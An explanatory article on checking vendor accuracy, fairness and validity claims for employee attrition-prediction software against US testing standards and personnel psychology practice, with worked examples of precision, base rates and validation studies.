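# Validating vendor claims about workplace prediction algorithms with personnel psychology standards

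## Workplace prediction tools and the vocabulary of validation

Workplace prediction tools are software that uses an employer's data to estimate something about a worker, such as how likely that person is to resign, and passes the estimate to a manager. Employers buy them from large human-resources software companies like Oracle and Workday, and from smaller specialists. For about a century, personnel psychologists, who study hiring, appraisal and promotion, have examined whether written tests and interviews give employers useful information about a person. They call this work validation, and its methods and terms apply to a resignation forecast much as they do to a typing test.

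### What the tools do

An attrition model produces an attrition score, which estimates how likely an employee is to leave within a stated period. Oracle's *How Voluntary Termination Is Predicted* describes a typical procedure. The software collects many facts about every employee, including time in grade, latest salary increase, performance rating and number of sickness absences in the previous year. It searches the records for patterns that separate people who resigned from everybody else, then applies those patterns to current staff. Each employee gets a percentage, and the manager can see which factors contributed most to it. The inputs can be quite personal. Oracle's *Predictive Attributes* includes the number of months since a worker's last sick day and the percentage change in sick days since the year before.

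Workday's Peakon product runs employee surveys. Workday's *Attrition Prediction Methodology* describes a model that combines survey answers with the survey response rate and length of service. The model calculates a risk for each employee but reports averages for segments of the company, such as the marketing department. It learned from millions of survey data points in the Peakon database, whereas Oracle's model learns from the customer's own records.

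Other models use data from daily work. *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes research models built on appraisals, reporting lines and communication records. Worklytics' *Predictive Attrition Insights* advertises a product that combines personnel records with "collaboration signals" from work tools.

Managers decide how to act on the score. Oracle (2020) gives the example of a top performer who has worked long hours without a holiday and received a below-average raise. The software flags this person to the manager and the personnel department, who can then act. The same score could also hurt an employee if a manager passes over likely leavers for promotion or training. A score used in such a decision becomes part of a selection procedure, the profession's term for any test, score or method used to make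 an employment decision, including promotion and retention.

Algorithmic management is the wider category of software that assigns, monitors, evaluates or disciplines workers. Some of this software only fills rosters and makes no predictions. Other tools rank workers on a leaderboard or cancel the shifts of those whose ratings fall too low, and employers who use them rely on a score much as they would with an attrition model.

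### How far employers use them

Estimates of how common these tools are depend heavily on what one counts. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) presents a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, who reported which of 15 kinds of tool their firms provided. The share who said their firm had at least one was 90% in the United States, an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition. The list ranges from tools that allocate schedules or record working time to tools that sanction poor performance, and a tool does not need to involve AI to count. Tools that evaluate workers were much rarer outside the United States, at 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan.

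Workers give lower figures. In late 2024 and early 2025, interviewers for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre phoned 70,316 people across the EU and asked whether automatic systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did things that managers usually do. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24% of workers had their hours or shifts set this way and 21% their tasks. Evaluation was less common, with 13% receiving automatic points or prizes, 12% appearing in automatic rankings, and 7% at risk of losing shifts if their rating dropped below a minimum. These figures exclude plain monitoring, which the OECD included. The researchers counted it separately and found that software recorded the working hours of 37%. Desmarais (2025), writing for Euronews, reports another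 Commission study, which found that a quarter of European workplaces used algorithms or AI to automate decisions traditionally made by managers. That is close to the 24%, but it counts workplaces rather than workers.

A newer survey covers the people who buy such software in the United States. SHRM, the association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. About 39% of respondents had AI in their own department, rising to 60% in the largest organisations. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27%, so tools aimed at existing employees are probably still the smaller part of the market. The survey also found that 56% do not formally measure whether their AI investments succeed.

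The OECD's 15 uses and the eight practices that the Joint Research Centre asked about do not include attrition scores, so the official figures describe scheduling, monitoring and ranking far better than they describe resignation forecasts. Several vendors clearly sell such forecasts, but it is much harder to establish how many employers act on them.

### Four claims

Vendors make four claims about these products, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

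One claim is that the score is accurate, meaning that people with high scores leave more often than people with low ones. For instance, UNLEASH's *Key behavioral metrics to help you identify attrition, according to experts* cites a study by the vendor Prodoscore in which falling email and calendar activity, together with Prodoscore's productivity score, was "89% accurate" at predicting departures.

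Another is that the score is fair, in the sense that it does not disadvantage people of one sex, age or ethnic group for reasons unrelated to the work. In the OECD survey, American managers commonly believed that algorithmic tools reduce bias in decisions, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase in bias. Workday makes its customers responsible for any testing that anti-discrimination law requires.

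Vendors also claim that a score measures what its name describes, usually just by choosing the name. Workday's model, for example, has an input called the "Loyalty score", which comes from one survey question asking employees how likely they would be to stay if another organisation offered them the same job. The score is the difference between their answer and a benchmark. Whether it measures loyalty depends on what the answers mean as well as what they predict.

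Finally, a vendor may claim that using the tool improves results. Visier, for example, promises buyers the insights they need "to keep more of your best people". Whether a firm keeps more of them depends on what its managers do with the score as much as on the software.

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP, 2022) holds that AI-based assessments for hiring and promotion should be fair, related to the job, predictive of performance or another relevant outcome, consistent, and documented well enough for an outsider to audit. It has no separate criterion for whether the employer ends up better off. *How to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence (AI) Based Employment Tools from Vendors*, Campion and Campion's guide for personnel chiefs, covers that question under return on investment. Both documents focus mainly on applicants, so applying them to current employees takes some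 adaptation.

### The terms, in a firm of 1,000 people

Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees buys an attrition model and scores everyone on 1 January. The firm flags the 150 people with the highest scores but, for the test, doesn't show managers the flags. By the end of the year, 100 people have resigned, including 60 of those flagged.

| | Resigned | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
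| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The score is the *predictor*. The outcome it is meant to predict, resignation within the year, is the *criterion*. The two are easy to confuse, particularly when the predictor is a survey question about leaving. Benzing (2025), in *Understanding Voluntary Turnover Through Employee Sentiment*, writes for Microsoft that asking employees about their intentions helps predict turnover, but the answers are not a complete proxy for who actually leaves.

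*Reliability* is the consistency of the scores. To estimate it, the firm could run the model again two weeks later, when little has changed, and correlate the two sets of scores. Many models always return the same score for the same inputs, so most of the inconsistency comes from the inputs, such as a survey answer that depends on the week someone has had or a performance rating that depends on which manager gave it. Reliability also limits how well a score can predict. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and any criterion cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a reliability of 0.64 caps the correlation at 0.8.

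The *base rate* is the share of people who show the outcome, which in this firm is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. *Sensitivity* is the share of leavers whom the model flagged, 60 of 100, or 60%. *Specificity* is the share of stayers whom it did not flag, 810 of 900, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who left, 60 of 150, or 40%. A manager using the list cares most about precision, and here more than half the people on it stayed. The everyday sense of "accurate" is looser than any of these terms. The model classified 870 of the 1,000 people correctly, or 87%, but a rule that flagged nobody would have classified 900 correctly.

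Precision changes with the base rate even if the model stays the same. If only 30 people resign in a slow year, and sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, the model flags 18 of the 30 leavers and 97 of the 970 stayers, so precision falls to about 16%. Oracle similarly cautions that the absolute risk of its "high-risk" group may still be low. Workday's labels are relative too. It labels a segment "Severe" if its risk is in the top 10% of the organisation, so even a firm that hardly anyone leaves could have severe segments.

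*AUC*, short for area under the curve, does not depend on the cut-off of 150. It is the chance that a randomly chosen leaver has a higher score than a randomly chosen stayer. With 100 leavers and 900 stayers, there are 90,000 pairs, and if the leaver has the higher score in 73,800 of them, the AUC is 0.82. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Personnel psychologists more often report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship. They call the correlation between a predictor and a criterion a *validity coefficient*. If we code flagged and resigned as 1, and their opposites as 0, the coefficient for this firm is 0.42. The highest it could have been is 0.79, because 150 flags cannot match 100 resignations exactly. In the slow year the coefficient drops to 0.27, although the model distinguishes leavers from stayers equally well.

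*Validity* is a broader idea than the coefficient. It is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score, so software cannot be valid in general. Our firm's figures might justify offering all 150 flagged people a conversation about their career, since each of the 90 false alarms would take up only an hour. They would not justify dropping the same 150 from the promotion list, where each false alarm would deny a loyal employee a promotion. Validity can also change with the workplace. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) studies a hiring platform that trains a separate model of 90-day attrition for each of three firms. The paper scores every application with all three models and examines why they disagree about the same applicants. It covers job applicants, not current staff, but an employer who buys an attrition model trained on other companies' employees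 has the same reason to check whether it works in its own workplace.

Validity evidence traditionally takes three forms. Content evidence shows that what a procedure covers matches what the job requires. Construct evidence shows that a score reflects the underlying characteristic it is supposed to measure, such as commitment to the employer. Criterion-related evidence shows that scores are statistically related to the criterion, as the coefficient of 0.42 does. Vendors of attrition models rely mostly on criterion-related evidence, and the testing standards cover how a proper study collects it.

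### How a tool can meet one claim and fail another

An accurate score may still be unfair. Suppose 100 of the firm's 900 stayers have a long-term illness, and the model, which counts sick days, wrongly flags 45 of them. The other 45 false alarms fall on the 800 healthy stayers. The model then wrongly flags 45% of the ill stayers and under 6% of the healthy ones, while the firm-wide precision, AUC and validity coefficient are unchanged. A comparison of outcomes between groups would reveal this difference, which an accuracy test alone would miss.

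A tool can also treat groups alike and still predict poorly. A lottery that flagged 150 names at random would treat every group alike on average, but it would catch only about 15 of the 100 leavers. Campion and Campion note that a hiring test with no group differences in scores may still be unreliable or invalid.

Accurate prediction also does not establish what a score measures. Workday notes that employees are generally more likely to leave in their first two years. A model could therefore predict resignations fairly well by counting months of service, and a vendor could sell the output as a measure of "disengagement". Although the forecasts would be sound, a manager who believed the label might look for unhappiness in employees who were merely new.

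The claim about results is the most loosely tied to the others. An accurate forecast can arrive too late to be useful. In Prodoscore's study, email and calendar activity dropped most steeply in the last three weeks before people left, when many of them had presumably already accepted another job. The reason for leaving may also be one that no manager can change, like a partner's move to another city. Conversely, a bad model might seem to work. If managers asked 150 employees whom the software had picked more or less at random what would make them stay, some of them might well stay. Resignations would fall, and the vendor could truthfully report that they fell after the firm bought the product, even though the scores had contributed only a reason to have the conversations.

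## What the testing standards require as proof

Three American documents, two from professional bodies and one from federal agencies, contain most of the rules for proving that a selection procedure works. They overlap heavily but differ on when an employer must produce evidence and how much of a score the employer must be able to explain.

### The three documents

The broadest testing standards are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publishes together with the American Psychological Association (APA) and AERA, the American Educational Research Association. They cover every kind of test, from school examinations to personality questionnaires. They list five sources of validity evidence: the content of the test, how people go about answering it, the internal structure of the scores, their relations with other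 variables, and the consequences of testing. A correlation between attrition scores and resignations is evidence about relations with other variables.

The current edition of the testing standards dates from 2014 and, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*, covers workplace tests and technology more fully than the previous one. It is being revised, and AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced who will lead the work. In a survey by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reported in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, respondents wanted the new edition to address AI and machine learning. At AERA's 2026 meeting, the committee was still presenting proposed changes, including to the chapters on scoring and documentation, and inviting comments. The 2014 edition remains in effect until the revision is finished.

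SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) applies the same ideas specifically to employment. SIOP spent three years aligning it with the 2014 Standards, and the APA adopted it as an official statement.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines in 1978 to help employers comply with discrimination law. Under the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2016), an employer needs validity evidence only when a procedure has an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group, so it can use an attrition score that has no such impact without any evidence. The professional rule is stricter. Speaking for SIOP in 2023, Tippins told the EEOC that validation is necessary whether or not adverse impact exists, because it shows how accurate and valuable the procedure is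 (*Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins*).

Under the Guidelines, an employer may rely on criterion-related, content or construct validity. The Principles instead treat validity as a single concept with several sources of evidence, which must support the employer's particular interpretation of a score. Proof that a score predicts resignation therefore doesn't justify a manager in reading it as a sign of poor performance.

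The two sets of rules also differ on job analysis, a systematic study of what a job involves and demands of the worker. Under the Guidelines, the employer reviews the job mainly to justify the criterion. The Principles also call for using job analysis to decide which skills and characteristics to measure, which is hard to apply to a model with hundreds of inputs that nobody chose with a particular job in mind.

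### When an attrition score counts as a selection procedure

The Guidelines apply to any procedure an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision. The listed decisions include hiring, promotion, demotion and retention, as well as selection for training or transfer if it leads to one of the others. EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of official questions and answers, adds dismissal to the list and confirms that the rules cover much more than written tests. "Retention" here means deciding who keeps a job, for instance in a round of layoffs, whereas software vendors use the word to mean persuading people to stay.

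Whether an attrition score falls under the Guidelines depends on how managers use it. Suppose a model flags 150 of a firm's 1,000 employees. If managers only invite those 150 to talk about their careers, it is hard to call that an employment decision. If they remove the 150 from the promotion list, the score has become a basis for promotion decisions and the Guidelines apply.

A firm can also turn a prediction score into a selection procedure without noticing. When an employer considers current staff for promotion or training without inviting applications, the EEOC treats the method of picking out candidates as "itself a selection procedure". A firm that keeps likely leavers off the longlist for a leadership programme is therefore using the score to select, even if a committee chooses from the remaining names. Retention bonuses are less clear, because the list of covered decisions does not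 mention pay but is open-ended.

The Guidelines do not apply to an employer's duties under the main federal statute on age discrimination or the Rehabilitation Act's provisions on disability, so a model that wrongly flags ill employees because it counts sick days could meet all their technical rules. The professional standards are broader, and Tippins lists age and disability among the personal characteristics that should not put anyone at an undue disadvantage on a test.

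### A local validation study, step by step

A firm that wants to know whether the model works on its own staff can run a criterion-related study. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, include technical standards for such a study, and professional practice covers most of what they don't specify.

The firm starts by writing down the decision the score will inform, such as which 150 people to invite for a conversation in January. The decision determines how much evidence is enough. Under the Guidelines, evidence that supports a simple cut-off may be too weak to support ranking people, if ranking has greater adverse impact. This matters because attrition software typically gives every employee a percentage, and a manager may well treat 34% as meaningfully worse than 31%.

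Next, Section 14A of the Guidelines, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), calls for a review of job information in any validity study, and normally a full job analysis. Certain outcomes, including absenteeism, production rate and length of service, are exempt from the full analysis if the employer can show that they matter in its own workplace. Tippins similarly holds that turnover needs less rigorous justification than most criteria. The job review for an attrition study can therefore be fairly light. The firm might show that turnover matters by reporting what it costs to replace an engineer. The exemption does not cover a claim about who would do well in a senior post, since the risk that someone will resign reveals little about whether they could do the work.

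The firm must then define the criterion more precisely than "leaving". It might choose voluntary resignation within twelve months of 1 January, and it must decide how to count people who retire, move to a subsidiary or resign just ahead of a dismissal. It must also keep the scores from anyone whose judgement affects the recorded outcome. If a supervisor who has seen the scores decides which departures count as voluntary, for example, the result is criterion contamination.

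The firm freezes the model, including its inputs and cut-off, before scoring anyone. Tippins notes that many AI platforms can update an algorithm whenever new data arrive, which makes it difficult to document the validity of each version or to compare people scored by different versions. The results of a study of January's version may not apply well to the version managers see in October.

On 1 January the software scores everybody, and the firm stores the results where no manager can see them. If managers saw the list and persuaded 20 flagged people to stay, those 20 would count as false alarms and make a useful model look worse than it is. If managers sidelined flagged people instead, some might resign for that reason, which would make a poor model look better. The firm then waits a year. The main drawback of this design is that the firm gets no benefit from the software during that time.

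At the end of the year the firm calculates the correlation between scores and resignations. The Guidelines generally call for statistical significance at the 0.05 level, meaning that chance alone would produce a relationship that strong no more than one time in 20. They set no minimum correlation, so a weak relationship can pass the test in a large firm. If the list of 150 included 23 of the 100 leavers, when a random list would include about 15, the correlation would be only 0.07 but it would pass, although 127 people on the list had stayed. The Guidelines partly address this by calling for close review of a low correlation from a large sample if the adverse impact is large. A buyer who reads "statistically significant" in a brochure should still ask for the correlation and the precision.

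The model will look more accurate than it is if it is tested on data that helped to shape it. The Guidelines warn about relying on a few predictors after trying many, and about tuning statistical weights to a single sample. If a vendor tries 40 predictors unrelated to resignation, about two will be statistically significant at the 0.05 level by chance. Cross-validation guards against this by testing the finished model on people whose data was not used to build it. Because the firm froze its model in advance, the year's resignations already serve as new data. If the firm then moves the cut-off or drops an input to improve the result, it needs to test the altered version on another group of people.

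When the Guidelines call for a validity study, the employer should also look for alternatives that would work about as well with less adverse impact. For attrition, one alternative is a simple rule, such as talking to every employee in their first two years.

Finally, the employer documents the validation study. Section 15B of the Guidelines, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), covers what goes in the report, including the study's dates and locations and the time between collecting scores and outcomes. The employer must also keep the source data. For AI tools, Tippins adds that the record should explain how the developers chose the algorithm and built the model, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the calculations.

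### Predictive and concurrent designs

A predictive study collects scores first and outcomes later, while a concurrent study collects both at about the same time. For example, an employer might give a new test to its current sales staff and compare their scores with this year's sales, which takes weeks instead of a year. The Guidelines accept either design, as long as the sample resembles the people the employer would normally choose from. In a concurrent study, the employer must also consider whether current staff learned the tested skills on the job.

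The concurrent design has a logical problem when the outcome is resignation, because nobody on today's payroll has resigned. The firm could ask employees whether they intend to leave, but that would validate the score against intentions rather than resignations. It could also run a back-test, which applies the model to old records and compares the scores with what happened next. A back-test is quick but has its own sources of error.

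Both designs can suffer from range restriction, which shrinks a correlation when the sample covers only part of the range of scores. For example, a hiring test might correlate 0.40 with later sales across all applicants. If the firm hires only the top-scoring half, it has sales figures only for them, and their scores vary less. If scores follow a bell curve, the correlation among the people hired will be about 0.25, though the test is just as good. Leaving recent joiners out of an attrition study can have a similar effect, because they tend to have the highest risk.

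Psychologists' standard correction estimates the correlation in the full group as *rU* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)), where *r* is the correlation in the restricted sample and *U* is the standard deviation of scores in the full group divided by that in the sample. In the example, *U* is about 1.66, and the formula brings 0.25 back to roughly 0.40. The correction assumes that the relationship is a straight line with even scatter across the whole range, including the part where the firm has no outcome data.

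Corrections can greatly change the number a buyer sees. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, reviews research on machine learning in hiring and finds predictions about as strong as those from mental ability tests, which he puts at 0.20 uncorrected and 0.40 corrected. A vendor could honestly quote either figure, but the uncorrected one is what the study observed, so a buyer should ask for it along with a list of the corrections.

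### How many people a study needs

A small study will often miss a real relationship. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For a correlation *r*, a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, the approximate number of people is

*n* = 3 + (2.80 / *z*)², where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)).

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% significance level and 0.84 for the power. For small correlations, *z* is almost equal to *r*. With *r* = 0.20, *z* is 0.203, and the formula gives 191 plus 3, or 194 people.

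| True correlation | People needed | Leavers among them if 10% resign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 85 | 8 or 9 |
| 0.20 | 194 | about 19 |
| 0.10 | 783 | about 78 |
| 0.05 | 3,137 | about 314 |

Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the required sample size. The sample-size formula works best when both measures are continuous. Resignation is a yes-or-no outcome, so with only 19 leavers the calculation is rough, and two or three unexpected departures could change the result noticeably.

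These sample sizes are also minimums for detecting a relationship, and measuring its strength precisely takes more people. If a study of 194 people finds a correlation of 0.20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.33. A correlation of 0.06 would be nearly useless to a manager, while 0.33 would compare well with many hiring tests.

An employer with 100 staff has about an even chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20, so a non-significant result there is weak evidence that no correlation exists. Under the Guidelines, such a result need not discourage further investigation, and employers may combine jobs in one study if they involve substantially the same major work behaviours.

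### Using evidence from another employer

Many firms will never have enough leavers for their own study. Under Section 15A of the Guidelines, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), they can use documentation from studies carried out elsewhere, but an employer that borrows a criterion-related study must meet three conditions. The original study must satisfy the technical standards. Job analyses must show that people in both workplaces perform substantially the same major work behaviours. The study must also have examined fairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that forms a significant part of the employer's labour market. Even then, the employer cannot rely on the study if the two workplaces differ in ways likely to affect validity. Employers can also pool their staff in a cooperative study, which the Guidelines encourage.

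Section 9 of the Guidelines' *Complete Text* covers unacceptable substitutes for evidence, including promotional literature, testimonials from sellers and users, and assumptions based on a procedure's name. For example, an employer could not defend a "loyalty score" by pointing to its name.

*How to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence (AI) Based Employment Tools from Vendors* advises buyers to insist on a validity study in their own organisation, on the grounds that other organisations' data will not be enough if someone brings a legal challenge. This is stricter than the Guidelines, which allow evidence from elsewhere under certain conditions, but it is sensible advice for attrition scores. Resignations depend on local pay, managers and rival employers, so people in identical jobs at two firms can leave for quite different reasons.

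How the vendor builds the model also matters. Oracle's software learns from each customer's own records, so one customer's results come from a different model than the next customer will get. Workday trains a model on data from many companies, so a study at one firm at least tests a model that other firms also use.

### What SIOP and the vendor guide add for AI

In January 2023 SIOP published recommendations on validating AI-based assessments, which supplement its 2022 statement. Chris Nye, who chaired the task force, explained that concern about AI in employment decisions was growing and that governments were passing laws about it. The recommendations explain how existing professional requirements apply to software and do not create a separate, easier test for it.

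Tippins told the EEOC that researchers should settle the sample size in advance and that the people in the training data should resemble those whom the tool will score. Machine learning developers often report average prediction error instead of a correlation, so buyers cannot easily compare products. Until the profession agrees on how to convert between the two measures, developers can validate the finished scores in the traditional way. Tippins also warned that routines that shrink group differences may be inappropriate if they adjust scores according to group membership.

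The vendor guide turns the same requirements into 13 questions for buyers. SIOP describes it as the work of an expert panel convened by its charitable foundation, which published it with the CHRO Association, a body for chief human resources officers. Each question comes with red flags and with things to insist on. These are the ones that bear most directly on proof:

| Question for the vendor | Red flags | What to insist on |
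|---|---|---|
| What does the tool measure? | Attributes with little relation to the job; a model that nobody can inspect | Research evidence and a job analysis |
| How did you develop it? | A vague or illogical account | A development sample similar to the people it will score |
| Who developed it? | Entrepreneurs or programmers with no background in testing | Training and experience in assessment |
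| How reliable are the scores? | Inconsistent scores | Statistical evidence of reliability |
| How well does it predict? | Success stories, selected results, evidence only from other organisations | Statistics on performance, turnover or similar outcomes, preferably from the buyer's own organisation |
| What documents can we read? | Only presentations and marketing material | Technical reports on development and validation |

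According to the guide, many of its questions also apply to uses of AI other than hiring. The guide helps buyers spot a vendor with no evidence, but it is less useful for judging a vendor who has some, because it sets no threshold for how strong a correlation should be. The guide warns that some vendors leave out their failed studies. Buyers can't easily detect this, but they could ask for a list of every validation study the vendor has started, including those it abandoned.

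### Whether every predictor needs a reason

Psychologists broadly agree that a model must predict an outcome that matters, but they disagree about whether each input also needs an explanation of how it relates to the job. Personnel psychologists had this argument over biographical questionnaires long before machine learning, when some employers scored whichever answers happened to distinguish good workers from bad.

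Tippins, Oswald and McPhail (2021), in *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools*, call for evidence that a tool measures characteristics relevant to the job, whatever technology it uses. They distinguish information that people provide deliberately, such as an answer to an interview question, from incidental data that people barely control, such as mouse clicks and tone of voice. Tippins later testified that a correlation alone is not enough to show relevance.

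I think their best argument is about changing conditions. Suppose a model finds that people who send fewer emails tend to resign. If they send fewer emails because they are withdrawing from their work, the pattern may last. If the pattern appeared because one unhappy department had moved to a chat program, it will vanish when the rest of the company moves too, and the model will flag everybody. A test on new data from the same period would not reveal the problem, but an explanation would at least give someone a reason to check.

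Campion is more confident in prediction. He says machine learning can find relationships that simpler methods miss, including curved ones, where very high and very low levels of a trait are both bad signs. He also reports that almost all the studies that checked found no increase in adverse impact. The strongest argument for this view is that experts can give a plausible reason for using almost any input, even one that turns out not to predict well when the model is tested on new people. Requiring a reason may therefore exclude useful information and keep useless information that sounds relevant.

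Most of the evidence that Campion reviews comes from scoring job applications, interviews and assessments, which already relate to the job, so it is weaker support for a model that uses email traffic or sick days. Campion does not defend opaque models. He argues that people can inspect what many algorithms score, and that even the less transparent ones produce descriptions of their features. The guide he wrote with Emily Campion would allow a largely "black box" model only with explicit validation evidence that carries over to the buyer's organisation.

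The dispute would matter less if unexplained inputs added little accuracy. Tippins and colleagues cite the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who concluded in 2019 that AI was no better than simple, transparent models at predicting social outcomes. That may not hold for every workplace, but a firm can test it on its own staff by scoring everyone twice in the same validation study, once with every input and once with only those it can explain to the people concerned. If the full model identifies 60 of 100 employees who leave and the explainable one identifies 57, the firm loses little accuracy by dropping the unexplained inputs.

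## Accuracy tests on past personnel records

A firm that does not want to wait a year for a validation study can run a back-test instead, scoring everyone as of a past date using only what the firm knew then. A vendor can run the same test on its customers' records. Most advertised accuracy figures probably come from tests like this, but vendors rarely publish enough detail for a buyer to be sure.

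### The claims and the evidence behind them

The best-known claim comes from IBM. Its chief executive at the time, Ginni Rometty, told CNBC in 2019 that the company could forecast "with 95 percent accuracy" who would probably quit within six months, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *IBM predicts who's about to quit* (2019). IBM used the tool on its own workforce of about 350,000 and also sold it to clients. Diane Gherson, its personnel chief, said the software weighed thousands of factors, including time in the job, recent promotions and how a person's pay compared with pay inside and outside the company. The article does not report a test sample, a resignation rate or a definition of accuracy. The claim was vaguer a few months later, when Cotton (2019) reported in the technology magazine iStart that IBM could predict departures "without intervention" and "within a 95 percent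 range".

The words "without intervention" make the claim harder to check, because IBM's managers did intervene. Gherson described a software engineer whom the system flagged after three women from the same university programme had won promotions faster. The engineer got mentoring and more demanding assignments, and stayed. Nobody can know whether she would otherwise have left, so her case can't be counted as a correct prediction or a false alarm. IBM could have measured accuracy using only employees whose managers did nothing, but the tool prompted managers to act mainly for employees with scarce skills. The remaining employees would have been disproportionately low performers or people with less valuable skills, and a model might be more or less accurate for them than for others.

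Visier reports its accuracy relative to other methods. In Machine Learning Times, the company described running its software on anonymised customer data and finding it "up to 8x more accurate at predicting who will resign" over three months than "guesswork or intuition", and up to ten times more accurate for the 100 employees with the highest scores. Visier said it could validate its predictions against years of history and tens of thousands of departures. It has also advertised predictions "up to 17 times more accurate than other approaches", and lets customers check the forecasts.

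These multiples probably describe *lift*, the resignation rate among flagged people divided by the rate among everybody. If a firm of 10,000 loses 300 people in a quarter, a random list of 100 names would contain about three leavers, and a list ten times better would contain 30. That would be a strong result, but the other 70 people on the list would still stay. Lift is also limited because a list can't contain more than 100% leavers. If Visier's figure of 17 is a lift over random selection, it could only come from a group in which fewer than 6% of people left. "Up to" presumably refers to the best of several results, so the typical customer should expect less.

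Other vendors give no accuracy figure. Workday's *Employee Retention* promises "an accurate forecast of attrition risk" for groups of employees. The Next Web's *Best HR software with predictive turnover analytics for 2026* has a comparison table with columns for price and user rating, but none for accuracy.

Analysts who follow this market have been sceptical for years. Helen Poitevin of the research firm Gartner told SHRM that she doubted vendors' claims of 90% accuracy or better. Her colleague Brian Kropp, commenting on IBM's 2019 announcement, said it was still somewhat unknown how well such systems predict, though he thought they were more accurate than a manager's guess.

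### What 95% could mean

If 5% of staff leave within six months, a program that predicts nobody will leave is 95% accurate but identifies none of the people who leave. Taken literally, IBM's figure could therefore describe either a useless tool or a very good one.

Suppose instead that the 95% describes both sensitivity and specificity, so that the model catches 95% of leavers and correctly clears 95% of stayers. Precision then depends on the base rate *b*:

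precision = (sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)).

In a firm of 1,000 people with 100 leavers, the model flags 95 of the leavers and 45 of the 900 stayers, so its precision is 68% (95 of the 140 people flagged). Over a single quarter in which 30 people leave, the model flags 28 or 29 of them and 48 or 49 stayers, and precision falls to about 37%.

| Leavers per 1,000 staff | People flagged | Share of flagged people who leave |
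|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140 | 68% |
| 50 | 95 | 50% |
| 30 | 77 | 37% |
| 10 | 59 | 16% |

This model would flag about 33,000 people in a workforce the size of IBM's where 5% leave in six months, and half of those flagged would not leave in that time. Shortening the prediction window lowers precision because fewer people leave. A vendor that forecasts departures over the next 30 days needs a much better model than one that forecasts the next year to reach the same precision.

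A third possibility is that 95% of the people IBM flagged went on to leave. A model can reach that precision and still miss most leavers. If 100 people leave a firm and the model flags only 20 people, 19 of whom leave, it misses the other 81. The 20 it flags may also be people whose colleagues already expected them to leave. A buyer can settle the matter by asking for four counts: flagged people who left, flagged people who stayed, unflagged people who left, and unflagged people who stayed.

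### Tests on real employers' records

Published back-tests on real personnel records are scarce. Speer, Dutta and colleagues (2019) wrote *Here to stay or go?*, a guide to attrition modelling, because no single document turned academic research on turnover into practical advice. The guide covers how to plan a study, choose predictors, analyse the data and report the results, so it is more useful for methods than for accuracy figures.

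Hess (2025), in *A Comparison of Modern Machine Learning Methods for Applied Attrition Modeling*, found little applied research on attrition apart from some US military reports. Psychologists had mostly studied why people leave, and their models seldom explained more than 10 to 15% of the variation in who left, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.32 to 0.39. Most of those studies also tested each model on the same people used to fit it, which overstates its accuracy.

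Hess's own study is one of the more informative tests, because it used real records and reported several measures of accuracy. The data came from a contact centre in the United States, where about 11% of staff resigned each month. For each of seven months in 2023, Hess drew samples of 500 and up to 1,000 employees and used one month's information to forecast who would leave two months later. The inputs included hours, earnings, attendance, performance ratings and satisfaction surveys. Hess divided each month's employees at random into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had served as the test. These are the averages for four of the seven methods:

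| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| XGBoost | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.68 |

Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs to estimate a probability, and elastic net is a version that shrinks the weights of unhelpful inputs. Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits. Elastic net was the most accurate of the four, at 89%, but it identified only 1% of the leavers because it predicted that almost everybody would stay.

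XGBoost was the least accurate of the four models but the most useful. For every 1,000 employees, of whom about 110 left, it flagged roughly 82. Of those, 23 resigned, about two and a half times the nine expected in a random list of the same size. The model missed almost four in five leavers and wrongly flagged 59 people. In a firm where only 2% leave each month, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a precision of about 6%.

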